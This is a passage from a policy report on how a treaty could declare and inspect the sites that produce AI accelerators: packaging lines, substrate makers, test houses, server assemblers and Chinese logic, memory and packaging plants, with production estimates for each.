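A minimum size for declared packaging lines would defeat the purpose of the list, because even a very small line can package enough accelerators to matter. A line that handled 220 wafers a month, about 0.5% of AP8's capacity, could package 40,000 B200-size accelerators a year. A single wafer would yield about 15 finished B200s, which together have far more computing power than the 16 H100s that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows outside monitored facilities.

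A plant that processes 1,000 wafers a month and takes eight weeks to finish each one would also hold nearly 30,000 unfinished B200-size packages on any given day. Inspectors would need to count them when the agreement began, and again at intervals, before they could rely on the difference between parts received and accelerators shipped.

### Accelerators that avoid HBM and CoWoS

The processor designed by Cerebras, a US company, takes up almost an entire wafer. TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometre process. Instead of HBM, it uses SRAM, a fast type of memory that sits on the same silicon as the logic. Cerebras also uses its own packaging method instead of CoWoS, so a list built only around packaging plants would miss this processor.

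Cerebras was a minor exception until January 2026, when OpenAI agreed to take up to 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028. The company's current system contains one wafer-scale processor and draws about 23 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts would need roughly 32,600 wafers, or about 900 a month over three years. This is less than half a percent of the 5-nanometre wafers that Epoch AI estimates the world produced each month in late 2025, but each Cerebras wafer does the work of many ordinary accelerators.

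A wafer-scale processor is easy to declare at the logic fab because one mask set covers nearly the whole wafer, the wafer is not cut into dies, and no phone chip looks like it. The declaration should also list the site where Cerebras or its contractor assembles the processor, since that is where finished units first exist.

Groq's chips are harder to cover. They also rely on SRAM, but they are of ordinary size, and each first-generation chip held only about 230 megabytes, so a large model needs hundreds of them linked together. GlobalFoundries made that generation on a 14-nanometre process, without a leading-edge logic fab, an HBM plant or an advanced packaging line. The chips have a narrower use, because Groq designed them to run finished models, not to train new ones. Groq chose Samsung's 4-nanometre process for a later generation, which would put that fab on the list. Nvidia licensed Groq's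 technology in December 2025, so such designs may no longer come only from start-ups.

Other accelerators use cheaper memory. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, which uses GDDR7, the memory found on graphics cards. Like the Qualcomm design, Rubin CPX needs no large interposer.

The case for putting packaging first still holds, because the accelerators that do most of the world's AI training still have HBM, but packaging cannot be the only stage on the list. The mask-set register at the logic fabs should have a category for AI chips without HBM, and an output rule should cover any fab that makes them, even on a process older than 5 nanometres. Inspectors would lose the easy unit count for these chips and would have to count tested dies instead.

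### Panels instead of wafers

Very large packages fit poorly on round wafers. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with about ten large computing dies and 20 HBM stacks. If the package were square, only two would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, while four would fit on a square panel of the same width. This is partly why TSMC is developing a panel process, CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate).

Sources disagree about the timing of CoPoS. TrendForce's June report puts pilot production in mid-2027 and full production for Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028 or 2029, at Chiayi and in Arizona. Tom's Hardware places CoPoS in the 2030s. The pilot date matters more for a declaration than the full production date, because pilot lines can make usable accelerators.

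TSMC set up its CoPoS research line in 2025 at VisEra, a subsidiary in Hsinchu. In its 2022 annual report, TSMC lists VisEra separately from the plants it calls Advanced Backend Fabs. A declaration that copied that list would leave out the first site to work with the new process. A definition that referred to "wafers" would also miss it, because CoPoS uses panels. Panel lines should report packages started and finished, because a count in wafers a month would no longer be comparable.

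### How quickly a new line can start

A packaging line takes less time to set up than a leading-edge fab, mostly because of the building and the tools. TSMC took about three years to build and open its Zhunan packaging plant on an empty site. In August 2024 it bought the Innolux factory that became AP8, which Tom's Hardware listed among its operating plants by June 2026. By comparison, TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027.

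The difference in timing between fabs and packaging plants is smaller once the tools arrive. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment would start to enter the second Arizona fab in the last quarter of 2026, up to a year before production. In December 2025, TSMC was installing and testing equipment in the second phase of its Chiayi packaging plant, with production due in 2026.

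The tools are easier to obtain. According to TrendForce, CoWoS does not need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which cost more than $150 million each and come from a single supplier. Packaging tools come from many companies, and in July 2026 Chen put their delivery times at seven to nine months or more. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes a shortage of the same equipment, which now slows everyone but would disappear if demand fell.

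If companies had to report new tools only on arrival, inspectors might have less than a year before the line was ready, and a small line could start much sooner. The declaration should therefore require companies to report an order for chip-on-wafer or EMIB-T assembly tools when they place it, and toolmakers to file matching reports. At current delivery times, this would add at least seven months' notice. The same rules would need to cover second-hand tools, because a line of 220 wafers a month might need no more equipment than an OSAT could sell when it replaced an old line.

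## Substrate makers, test houses and server assemblers

Three other industries handle nearly every accelerator. Substrate makers supply the small circuit board at the bottom of the package, test houses find out which packages work, and server assemblers install the working ones in servers. Including all these firms would make the list much longer, since DIGITIMES tracks 24 publicly listed packaging and testing companies in Taiwan alone. The parties should add a firm only if inspectors could learn something from it that they can't learn from the fabs, memory lines and packaging plants.

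### Substrate makers

A substrate starts as a stiff core of resin and glass cloth. The maker presses a thin insulating film onto both sides, drills tiny holes in it with a laser, plates copper wiring over it, and repeats these steps until the board has enough layers. Each package needs one substrate, made to a design that fits only that type of package.

Ibiden of Japan is a leading supplier to Nvidia. Nvidia bought ¥122 billion of Ibiden's products in the year to March 2026, or 29% of group sales, according to Ibiden's annual report. If all of these products were substrates, Nvidia accounted for half of Ibiden's electronics sales, up from 38% a year earlier. AI's share of those sales could be somewhat different, because Nvidia also sells graphics and network chips and some of Ibiden's other customers make accelerators too.

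Ibiden's newest plant, at Ono in Gifu Prefecture, was due to start mass production in October 2025, mainly for AI servers (Ibiden, 2025). The company has several other electronics plants in Gifu and one in Penang, Malaysia. Its Philippine plant will keep making PC substrates, according to SemiMedia. In March 2026, its Gama plant, also in Gifu, had a building worth ¥36 billion but only ¥12 million of machinery and 26 employees, so it was probably not yet making substrates in volume.

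Unimicron of Taiwan, a major competitor, has plants in Taiwan and China. It also makes ordinary circuit boards, and it publishes no AI figure as clear as Ibiden's. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film. Its film plants are in Kawasaki and Gunma, according to older company statements. The film also goes into substrates for PC processors, so Ajinomoto's sales would reveal very little about accelerators.

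Ibiden's figures suggest that substrate orders are a fairly late sign of how many accelerators a designer plans to make. At the end of March 2026 it had ¥39 billion of unfilled electronics orders, about two months' sales. A logic wafer spends longer than that in the fab, so the fab has probably already started the wafers when a typical order reaches Ibiden, and inspectors would have learned of them sooner from the mask-set register. Customers also give forecasts and sometimes pay in advance, but a forecast is easier to change or deny than an order.

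Investment plans give much longer notice. Ibiden (2026) announced a plan to spend about ¥500 billion on its electronics business over three years, mainly at Gama and Ono. However, such plans cover substrates for every kind of customer, and Ibiden already publishes them.

Inspectors could make better use of substrate shipments as a second count. If suppliers had shipped 12,000 substrates of one design and a packaging plant had mounted 10,000 modules on them, the plant would have to account for the other 2,000. But a party could defeat this check cheaply by buying spare substrates and having the plant record them as scrap. Epoch AI estimates that auxiliary components, which include the substrate and power delivery, made up about 10% of the component cost of AI chips in late 2025. If the same share applies to the B200, which costs about $6,400 to make, its substrate costs less than $640, and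 spares for 10,000 accelerators would cost under $6.4 million.

### Test houses

Wafer probe tests each die before the wafer is cut, and final test checks the finished package. Burn-in then runs the package at high temperature, and usually at raised voltage, so that weak parts fail early. In system-level test, the package runs real software on a board. The test machine sorts each part into a bin, such as full specification, lower specification or reject. Designers commonly program a unique number into fuses on the die, and test logs can record each result under that number.

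Final test is therefore the first stage where anyone knows how many working accelerators exist. A packaging plant that does its own testing has this count. If it sends packages elsewhere for testing, it knows only how many it shipped, including some that don't work. Scher and Thiergart propose locating chips at an initial point, for example by monitoring fabs, and tracking them from then on. Final test is a better starting point than the fab because by then each unit has a number and a known performance.

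King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) of Taiwan tests chips for Nvidia and ranks second in the world among companies that specialise in testing, according to TVBS News (2026). Its main plants are in Hsinchu and Miaoli. In May 2026 it opened a plant in Singapore that can do all four kinds of test (KYEC, 2026). KYEC previously owned a subsidiary in Suzhou, China, although The Straits Times' *Taiwanese chip testing firm’s new Singapore facility to create over 300 jobs* (2026) calls the Singapore plant its first overseas test plant. In April 2024 KYEC agreed to sell its 92% stake in the Suzhou subsidiary to a group that included TongFu, a Chinese packaging company. A declaration should require the buyer of a test plant to keep the seller's records.

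KYEC also plans a US plant costing up to $1.4 billion. When CNA reported the plan in July (*Nvidia supplier King Yuan Electronics to invest up to $1.4 billion*), KYEC had not disclosed the plant's location or construction timetable. According to 聯合新聞網, Nvidia agreed in October to prepay for US test capacity, and KYEC will deduct the payment from later fees. Test houses should report such contracts at signing, because customers reserve capacity well before the first accelerator arrives for testing.

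The closest public figure for KYEC's AI share is its data-processing revenue, which was 33.9% of the total in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *King Yuan Electronics Company (2449) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). This category probably includes chips for PCs and ordinary servers. Consumer products brought in another 31.1%, so detailed reports on every product would expose much unrelated work. They would do the same at the OSATs. ASE, for example, expected about $1.6 billion from leading-edge packaging and testing in 2025, a little over a tenth of its packaging and testing sales.

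A test house can change products quickly if it has the designer's test program, suitable cooling and a load board, which is the circuit board that connects a particular chip to the test machine. In January 2026 DIGITIMES reported that KYEC had recovered over 80% of its stolen load boards and other equipment. There is no sign that the thief wanted to test accelerators, but the theft shows that load boards can leave a plant without permission. The operator should therefore register load boards for accelerators much as a fab registers masks.

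TVBS News reports that AI chips need longer tests and that test capacity is becoming a bottleneck. Inspectors could divide the hours a machine ran by the test time per unit to calculate the maximum number of units it could have tested. But a government making accelerators for itself could skip final test, install every package in a server and discard those that failed. The test count therefore can't replace the count of modules at the packaging plant.

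### Server assemblers

Server assemblers mount accelerators on boards with processors and power supplies. They fit the boards into trays and the trays into racks, and add cooling and network cables. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 18 trays hold four accelerators each. Different plants, sometimes in different countries, may build the boards, trays and racks.

Most of the public figures for these companies are from 2025 and mix accelerators with other products.

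| Firm | Main server sites | AI share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | Taiwan, China, Mexico; expanding in Texas | Cloud and networking 41% of revenue, second quarter of 2025 | Company; CNA for Texas |
| Quanta | Taiwan, California, Tennessee, Thailand | Over 60% of server sales, early 2025 | Company |
| Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico; expanding in Texas | No comparable figure | Company; CNA for Texas |
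| Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary | Taiwan, Mexico, Malaysia | No comparable figure | Company |
| Supermicro | California, Taiwan, Netherlands | Over 70% of revenue, year to June 2025 | Company |

Fabs and packaging plants usually don't know which data centre will receive a particular accelerator, but the assembler that completes the rack usually knows the customer and the delivery address. Inspectors could use this information to track accelerators, but they would learn almost nothing new about production from it.

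A list of assemblers would also be hard to complete. Installing a finished accelerator in a server doesn't require a cleanroom or rare machines, and a cloud company can do it itself. If inspectors watched Foxconn's plants closely, a party could send accelerators to a small workshop instead.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, server assembly plants would need monitoring as computing sites even if the production declaration left them out. The draft limits unmonitored chips to 16 H100-equivalents. By Nvidia's published figures for 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 is equivalent to more than two H100s, so one server with eight B200s exceeds the limit. A full NVL72 rack is equivalent to more than 160 H100s. Assemblers run each rack for hours or days before shipping it, so the plant briefly operates a cluster more than ten times the limit.

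### One batch from final test to rack

Suppose a packaging plant sends 10,000 B200-class packages to a test house and the customer wants NVL72 racks. The figures below are illustrative, since companies don't publish these yields.

| Stage | Accelerators | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Received for final test | 10,000 | |
| Passed at full specification | 9,290 | 410 passed at a lower specification; 300 rejected |
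| On working boards | 9,200 | 90 on boards awaiting repair |
| Installed in 127 racks | 9,144 | 56 kept as spares |

Testing is the first step at which the count of accelerators can go wrong. A good part may fail because of a dirty contact and pass on the second attempt, which leaves two entries in the log. Inspectors should count the unique ID numbers stored in the chips' fuses instead of tests, or they will count some accelerators twice.

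The 300 rejects are the most serious problem. A package may fail because one HBM stack is dead or one die runs too slowly, yet still work with that stack switched off or at a lower speed. Months later, the designer might sell such packages as a cheaper product. If half of the 300 were usable, they would provide about 20 times the computing power that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities. A rejected package should stay in the count until inspectors have seen it destroyed. This must include rejects that the test house sends back to the designer for failure analysis, because they leave the site with little commercial value on paper.

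The 410 accelerators that passed at a lower specification may go to a different assembler under another product name. An inspector comparing the test house's total with the rack plant's deliveries would find them missing, although nobody had done anything wrong. The test house should report them as accelerators from the start, with their bin and destination.

The board plant gives each board its own serial number, and one board may carry several accelerators. A repair can replace an accelerator without changing the board's number. In 2023 the trade press described Chinese workshops that moved processors from gaming cards onto new boards for AI servers. A board number is therefore poor evidence of which processors the board carries. The assembler needs to record the fuse number of every accelerator on each board and update the record after repairs.

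Another gap arises when a chip designer or cloud company owns the accelerators while the assembler builds the servers, because the accelerators then never appear in the assembler's purchases. Inspectors would need records of goods arriving and leaving, including spares and units that customers returned after a failure.

### Declaring or keeping records

The parties could make these firms full declarants, which report their sites and output regularly and accept routine visits. They could instead require the firms only to keep records and show them to inspectors on request, or impose no duty at all.

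Final-test sites should be full declarants, but only for accelerators and the machines that test them. These sites hold the only complete count of working units, and many accelerators go through sites already listed for packaging. The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality, because test logs show yields and the number of units in each bin. Routine reports could give totals and fuse numbers, and inspectors could read the detailed results at the plant.

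Substrate makers need only keep records of the design number, quantity and destination of each shipment of substrates for accelerators. Inspectors could ask for these records when a packaging plant's figures don't add up. Companies that make the film used in substrates need no duties.

Server assemblers should also keep records linking fuse numbers to boards, racks and delivery addresses. The parties wouldn't have to find every assembler in advance if they allowed test houses and chip designers to ship accelerators only to firms that had accepted this duty. Each assembler would have to apply the same condition when it passed boards or trays to another plant. The shipping records would then provide an up-to-date list of assemblers, including small ones.

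A firm can rewrite its records before an inspector asks for them. To guard against this, each firm could deposit a hash of its records with the inspectors every month, as a fab would for its layout files. Some entries could still be false from the start, so inspectors would also need to compare a sample with the records of the firm's suppliers and customers.

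## Chinese logic, memory and packaging sites

Chinese-owned plants form a second production chain, which makes accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend series. Its sites are harder to list than TSMC's or SK hynix's because some of the companies are only a few years old, they disclose little about their most advanced lines, and outsiders disagree about who owns several of the fabs.

Company filings usually confirm that a plant exists and what kind of chip it makes. Most information about advanced processes, capacity and HBM comes from analysts or from anonymous sources in the press. Another source of names is the US Entity List, which covers foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. The US government added the memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, the chipmaker SMIC in 2020, the memory maker YMTC and the fab company PengXinWei in 2022, and the memory company SwaySure in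 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was still not on the list in September 2025. A declaration that copied the list at that time would have left out the most important memory company in the chain.

### SMIC and the fabs linked to Huawei

SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (August 2026). SMIC makes the dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators and for those of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. Its advanced lines are in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen.

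Sources disagree on whether these fabs meet the 5-nanometre threshold used for the foreign list. SMIC's newest process in mass production is N+3. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*, which relays a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, calls it equivalent to 5 nanometres. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor put N+3 in the 7-nanometre class. Epoch AI also calls it a 7-nanometre process and estimates that it fits half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

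On the stricter reading, a 5-nanometre rule would leave out every Chinese logic fab in production. The parties should therefore set the threshold at the 7-nanometre class, or name SMIC's processes in the annex along with their planned successors, N+4 and N+5. China would be more likely to accept the 7-nanometre threshold, because it would apply to everybody. That threshold would add some older TSMC and Intel fabs to the list, but under the lighter rule for logic fabs they would have to file detailed reports only if they made accelerator dies.

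SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet scanners and prints the finest layers in several passes, with etching and other steps in between. Each pass takes machine time and can add defects. According to Patel and colleagues, one scanner model that ASML may still sell to China, even to some SMIC sites, is fully capable of 7-nanometre-class work. The arrival of a scanner works as a trigger for declaring a new TSMC fab, but it would be a poor sign of an advanced line in China, because chipmakers also use scanners of this kind for much older processes. The masks and the process recipe are better evidence.

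The extra steps also make production slower. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. If SMIC started 5,000 Ascend wafers a month, about 40,000 wafers' worth of dies would be in production when a declaration took effect. At TSMC's pace, there would be about 15,000.

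Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by a factor of three. In February 2026 Nikkei estimated that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. SemiAnalysis, which published the work by Patel and colleagues, expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all Chinese processes at 28 nanometres and below, which would leave much less for 7 nanometres.

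Part of the gap may arise because Nikkei's figure is for wafers started, whereas SemiAnalysis estimates how many wafers the installed lines could process. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, has said that some of the company's new tools might not form production lines in 2026 because it had been unable to buy the equipment that goes with them.

SMIC's own reports aren't enough to resolve this. The company shipped 2.9 million wafers in the second quarter of 2026, counted as 8-inch equivalents, or about 430,000 12-inch wafers a month. The estimates above put advanced chips at between under 5% and about 14% of that total. None of those estimates gives a figure for each fab, so the first declaration would have to establish how SMIC divides advanced production among its three cities.

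The fabs linked to Huawei are even less certain. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed Huawei owned and operated a group of new fabs, and cited reporting that the fabs' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. As of August 2026, however, SMIC was still the only mass producer at 7 nanometres. Nikkei gave a more modest account in February, describing PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao as building pilot lines and development capacity, partly for processes more advanced than 10 nanometres.

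| Logic site | What is reported | Basis | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC Shanghai | 7-nanometre-class production | Company for the fabs; SemiAnalysis and press for the process | Full |
| SMIC Beijing and Shenzhen | Advanced capacity, expanding | Company for the fabs; SemiAnalysis for the process | Full for any 7-nanometre-class line |
| PengXinWei, Shenzhen | Pilot or development lines | Entity List, 2022; Nikkei, February 2026 | Development fab |
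| Dongguan Guangmao, Dongguan | Pilot or development lines | Nikkei, February 2026 | Development fab |
| Other fabs attributed to Huawei | Under construction or being equipped | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Check ownership and process |
| Hua Hong, Shanghai and Wuxi | Expanding 28- and 22-nanometre production with Huawei's help | Nikkei, February 2026 | None yet; check for new processes |

The declaration should list these fabs by address and operator. It could then include a site even if the parties still disagreed about whether Huawei, a local government or an investment fund controlled it. Each entry should also name the fab's main customer, because a fab that works only for Huawei belongs in the Ascend supply chain regardless of who owns it.

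### How yield changes the count

An example from Epoch AI shows why estimates of Ascend production vary so much. If 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone processor work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The calculation uses the formula Y = e^(−DA), where Y is the yield, D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die area.

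Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. The dies-per-wafer formula used earlier gives about 80 of the larger dies per wafer, or 143 of the smaller ones. The table shows how many accelerators 10,000 wafers would supply, before packaging losses.

| Phone-chip yield | Ascend 950 die yield | Ascend 950s | Ascend 910C die yield | Ascend 910Cs |
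|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 94,000 | 3% | 14,000 |
| 70% | 35% | 252,000 | 18% | 71,000 |
| 85% | 62% | 445,000 | 45% | 182,000 |

So the same 10,000 wafers could produce 94,000 Ascend 950s or nearly five times as many. For the 910C, which has larger dies, the high figure is 13 times the low one. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 to improve the yield.

The lowest figures are probably too pessimistic, since designers can often switch off a faulty block and still use the die. VnEconomy reports that in 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated the yield of SMIC's 7-nanometre process at about 30%, but doesn't give the die size. That yield would be close to the middle row if it was for an accelerator die the size of the 950's, but if it was for a phone chip, SMIC's process would be worse than in any row of the table.

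Even at a low yield, SMIC would have enough wafers for Huawei's planned production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. If 80% survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier models, making them would take about 4,400 wafers a month at the middle yield and 11,800 at the lowest. Both figures are below 20,000, the upper limit of Nikkei's estimate.

But Huawei has to share those wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's output as a more immediate limit for the industry than chip design. Cambricon alone is targeting half a million accelerators for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC also makes phone processors on the same family of processes, so it would need a mask-set register like the one suggested for TSMC.

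### CXMT and the smaller memory makers

CXMT has two DRAM fabs in Hefei and one in Beijing. Each can process about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (November 2026). UDN's *長鑫高頻寬記憶體 2026年量產* reported that TrendForce forecast almost the same total for 2026 in October 2025, at 290,000 to 300,000 wafers a month. Estimates of how much of this capacity goes into HBM vary much more.

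| Memory site | Status, November 2026 | Part in HBM | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT Hefei, two fabs | Producing DRAM | Samples and early production; fab not specified | Company for the fabs; press for HBM |
| CXMT Beijing | Producing DRAM | As above | Company for the fab; press for HBM |
| CXMT Shanghai, DRAM fab | Under construction; volume production due in 2027 | HBM lines planned | Press |
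| CXMT Shanghai, packaging plant | Under construction; due by the end of 2026 | Stacking and packaging | Press |
| CXMT, new Hefei and second Beijing fabs | Hefei under construction; Beijing in funding talks | Not known | Press |
| XMC, Wuhan | Operating as a specialty foundry | Line for 3,000 wafers a month under construction since 2024 | Company for the fabs; press for the HBM line |
| YMTC, Wuhan fabs 1 and 2 | Producing flash; small DRAM test line | None confirmed | Company for the fabs; press for DRAM |
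| YMTC, Wuhan fab 3 | Being equipped; about half its output planned as DRAM | None confirmed | Press |
| Fujian Jinhua, Jinjiang | Producing older DRAM, about 90% of it for Huawei | None confirmed | Company for the fab; press for the customer |
| SwaySure, Shenzhen | DRAM line under construction | None confirmed; an analyst doubts the line could make HBM | Press |

Reports of CXMT's move into HBM have been premature before. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a claim that mass production of HBM2 had begun. In October 2025, UDN expected full production of HBM3 in 2026. But in April 2026, ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT was still ordering HBM3 materials only in sample quantities, and quoted an industry source who doubted that mass production would start that year.

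By September CXMT had begun risk production of HBM3E, and Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. In late October Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months, with 20 to 30% of the chips usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. They also said the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 in tests, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project.

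*How to Catch a GPU* counts SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as the only HBM producers, which is still roughly right for volume production. A list based on capability would already include CXMT, while a list based on output would include it once it made its first HBM3E for a customer.

Forecasts of CXMT's HBM output are hard to compare. SemiAnalysis expected the company to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, according to Epoch AI. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast about 2 million stacks for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC can supply enough HBM for 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, which use four stacks each. It assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which implies that the two companies would make roughly 1.2 million stacks, before packaging losses. Even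 that looks high for 2026 if CXMT only began limited HBM3E production late in the year, unless it was also making unreported quantities of HBM3.

Tom's Hardware gives the planned capacity of CXMT's Shanghai packaging plant as about 30,000 "units" a month, which could mean stacks or wafers. If they are stacks, the plant could supply 90,000 Ascend 950DTs a year. If they are wafers, it could make about 490,000 stacks a month, assuming room for 524 dies on each wafer, eight dies in each stack and a quarter of the output usable. The declaration should therefore require the plant to report both the wafers it receives and the stacks it finishes.

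A declaration organised by parent company could lose a site when its ownership changes. XMC, formerly YMTC's foundry unit, left YMTC's control in July 2026, so such a declaration could have lost XMC's Wuhan site that month, although the reported HBM line was still under construction. YMTC also needs watching because it already bonds wafers together to make flash memory and is now testing DRAM. The parties should list XMC's line at once, and visit YMTC, Fujian Jinhua and SwaySure to check for equipment that makes TSVs or stacks dies. They also need to decide who declares foreign-owned plants in China, such as SK hynix's in Wuxi.

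The source of Huawei's own memory is also unclear. The Ascend 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0. Huawei calls both HBM but has not said where or how they are made, according to Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Tom's Hardware names CXMT as Huawei's partner. Epoch AI thinks the memory in the 950PR is probably not HBM but closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. A published image of the chip appears to show memory modules too far from the computing dies for HBM.

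### Packaging plants

Chinese memory companies rely more on outside packagers than SK hynix, Samsung and Micron do. The packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to make the vias and stack the dies from CXMT's wafers, according to Patel and colleagues. A rule that covered HBM stacking only at memory companies would miss this capacity.

| Packaging site | What is reported | Basis | Entry |
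|---|---|---|---|
| JCET, Jiangyin | Dense packaging of several dies; capacity for HBM vias and stacking | Company for packaging; SemiAnalysis, September 2025, for HBM | Main for lines that stack HBM or join it to logic |
| Tongfu, Nantong | DRAM and flash packaging; HBM samples | Filings for DRAM and flash; press for HBM | Main if a visit confirms HBM work |
| SJ Semiconductor, Jiangyin | Interposer packaging | Company, 2025; Entity List, 2020 | Main |
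| Huatian, several sites | General packaging experience | Epoch AI, 2026 | Check lines |

SJ Semiconductor began as an affiliate of SMIC, but SMIC sold its stake in 2021, so SJ Semiconductor's plant would now need its own entry. Tongfu mentions only DRAM and flash packaging in its filings, while the press reports that it has sampled HBM. Both could be accurate, since a company does not have to disclose a trial line that brings in little money.

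It is also uncertain which plant packages the Ascend. Epoch AI refers only to Huawei's "back-end manufacturing partners". The parties would therefore have to list every Chinese line that can join logic to memory, then remove those that turned out to do other work.

A new kind of site, the bonding plant, may join the list before 2030. Huawei is developing a process called LogicFolding, which splits a processor between two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face with tiny copper pads. It planned to use the process first in a 2026 phone processor and expects the first Ascend made with it in 2030. Bonding would happen between the logic fab and the packaging line, so a list that covers only those two stages could miss the plant.

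Much of the equipment for this work is outside US export controls. Epoch AI reports that the Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of tools for bonding individual dies to wafers, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Some of those machines may do other work, but their owners should declare them on delivery, because waiting for the first folded Ascend chip would give the parties no warning.

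### Ascend production after the HBM cut-off

The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies had by then bought about 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. These would be enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight stacks each.

Because of this stock, the controls did not reduce Ascend production in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 800,000. They reject an estimate of 200,000. Many of the dies came from TSMC through an intermediary, so these totals overstate what Chinese fabs and memory plants could produce by themselves.

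Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. Epoch AI groups the chips by the source of their memory.

| Model | Memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably LPDDR-type, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
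| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

By this estimate, Huawei would make 750,000 accelerators with HBM in 2026, slightly fewer than in 2025. All the growth in total production would come from the 950PR, which has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Patel and colleagues had expected total production to fall in 2026 unless Huawei got more foreign HBM, and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei responded by aiming the 950PR at a narrower task, the early stage of answering a user's request, which depends less on memory speed.

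Domestic HBM had therefore not replaced imports by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it would go into about a third of the HBM-equipped Ascends, and fewer if CXMT started production late. The figures for smuggled memory are less reliable than the rest because Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors. It calls the result highly speculative.

Prices also point to a shortage. Chinese buyers were paying several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels in September 2026, according to Reuters' sources. Mint reports that Huawei raised its indicated price for a 950DT card by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. Export controls don't explain the whole increase, because the worldwide shortage also contributed.

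Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, which will make CXMT's Shanghai plants more important to the list. The 950PR is a reason to change the rule sooner. If Epoch AI is right about that chip's memory, half of all Ascends made in 2026 contain no HBM, and an HBM-only rule would not cover the plants that make their memory. The declaration should cover any fab that makes DRAM for an accelerator package, but require detailed reports only on that DRAM. This could bring in an ordinary CXMT production line in Hefei or Beijing before the company's first HBM plant opens.

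## Chip designers and design-service firms as declarants

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon own no fabs, memory lines or packaging plants, so a list of production sites leaves out the companies that decide which accelerators to make and how many. The parties could make these designers declarants too and require them to report their designs, orders and customers. Published treaty proposals have paid little attention to this option. *How to Catch a GPU* sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories such as fab inspections, production tracking and chip registries, but it has no category for duties on chip designers.

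### What the designer knows

A fab can count the wafers it made with a given mask set, but it may not know what the chip is for. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notes that contracts can forbid a fab from analysing a customer's design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance even if the fab does analyse it. The designer set the performance target before the fab saw the design.

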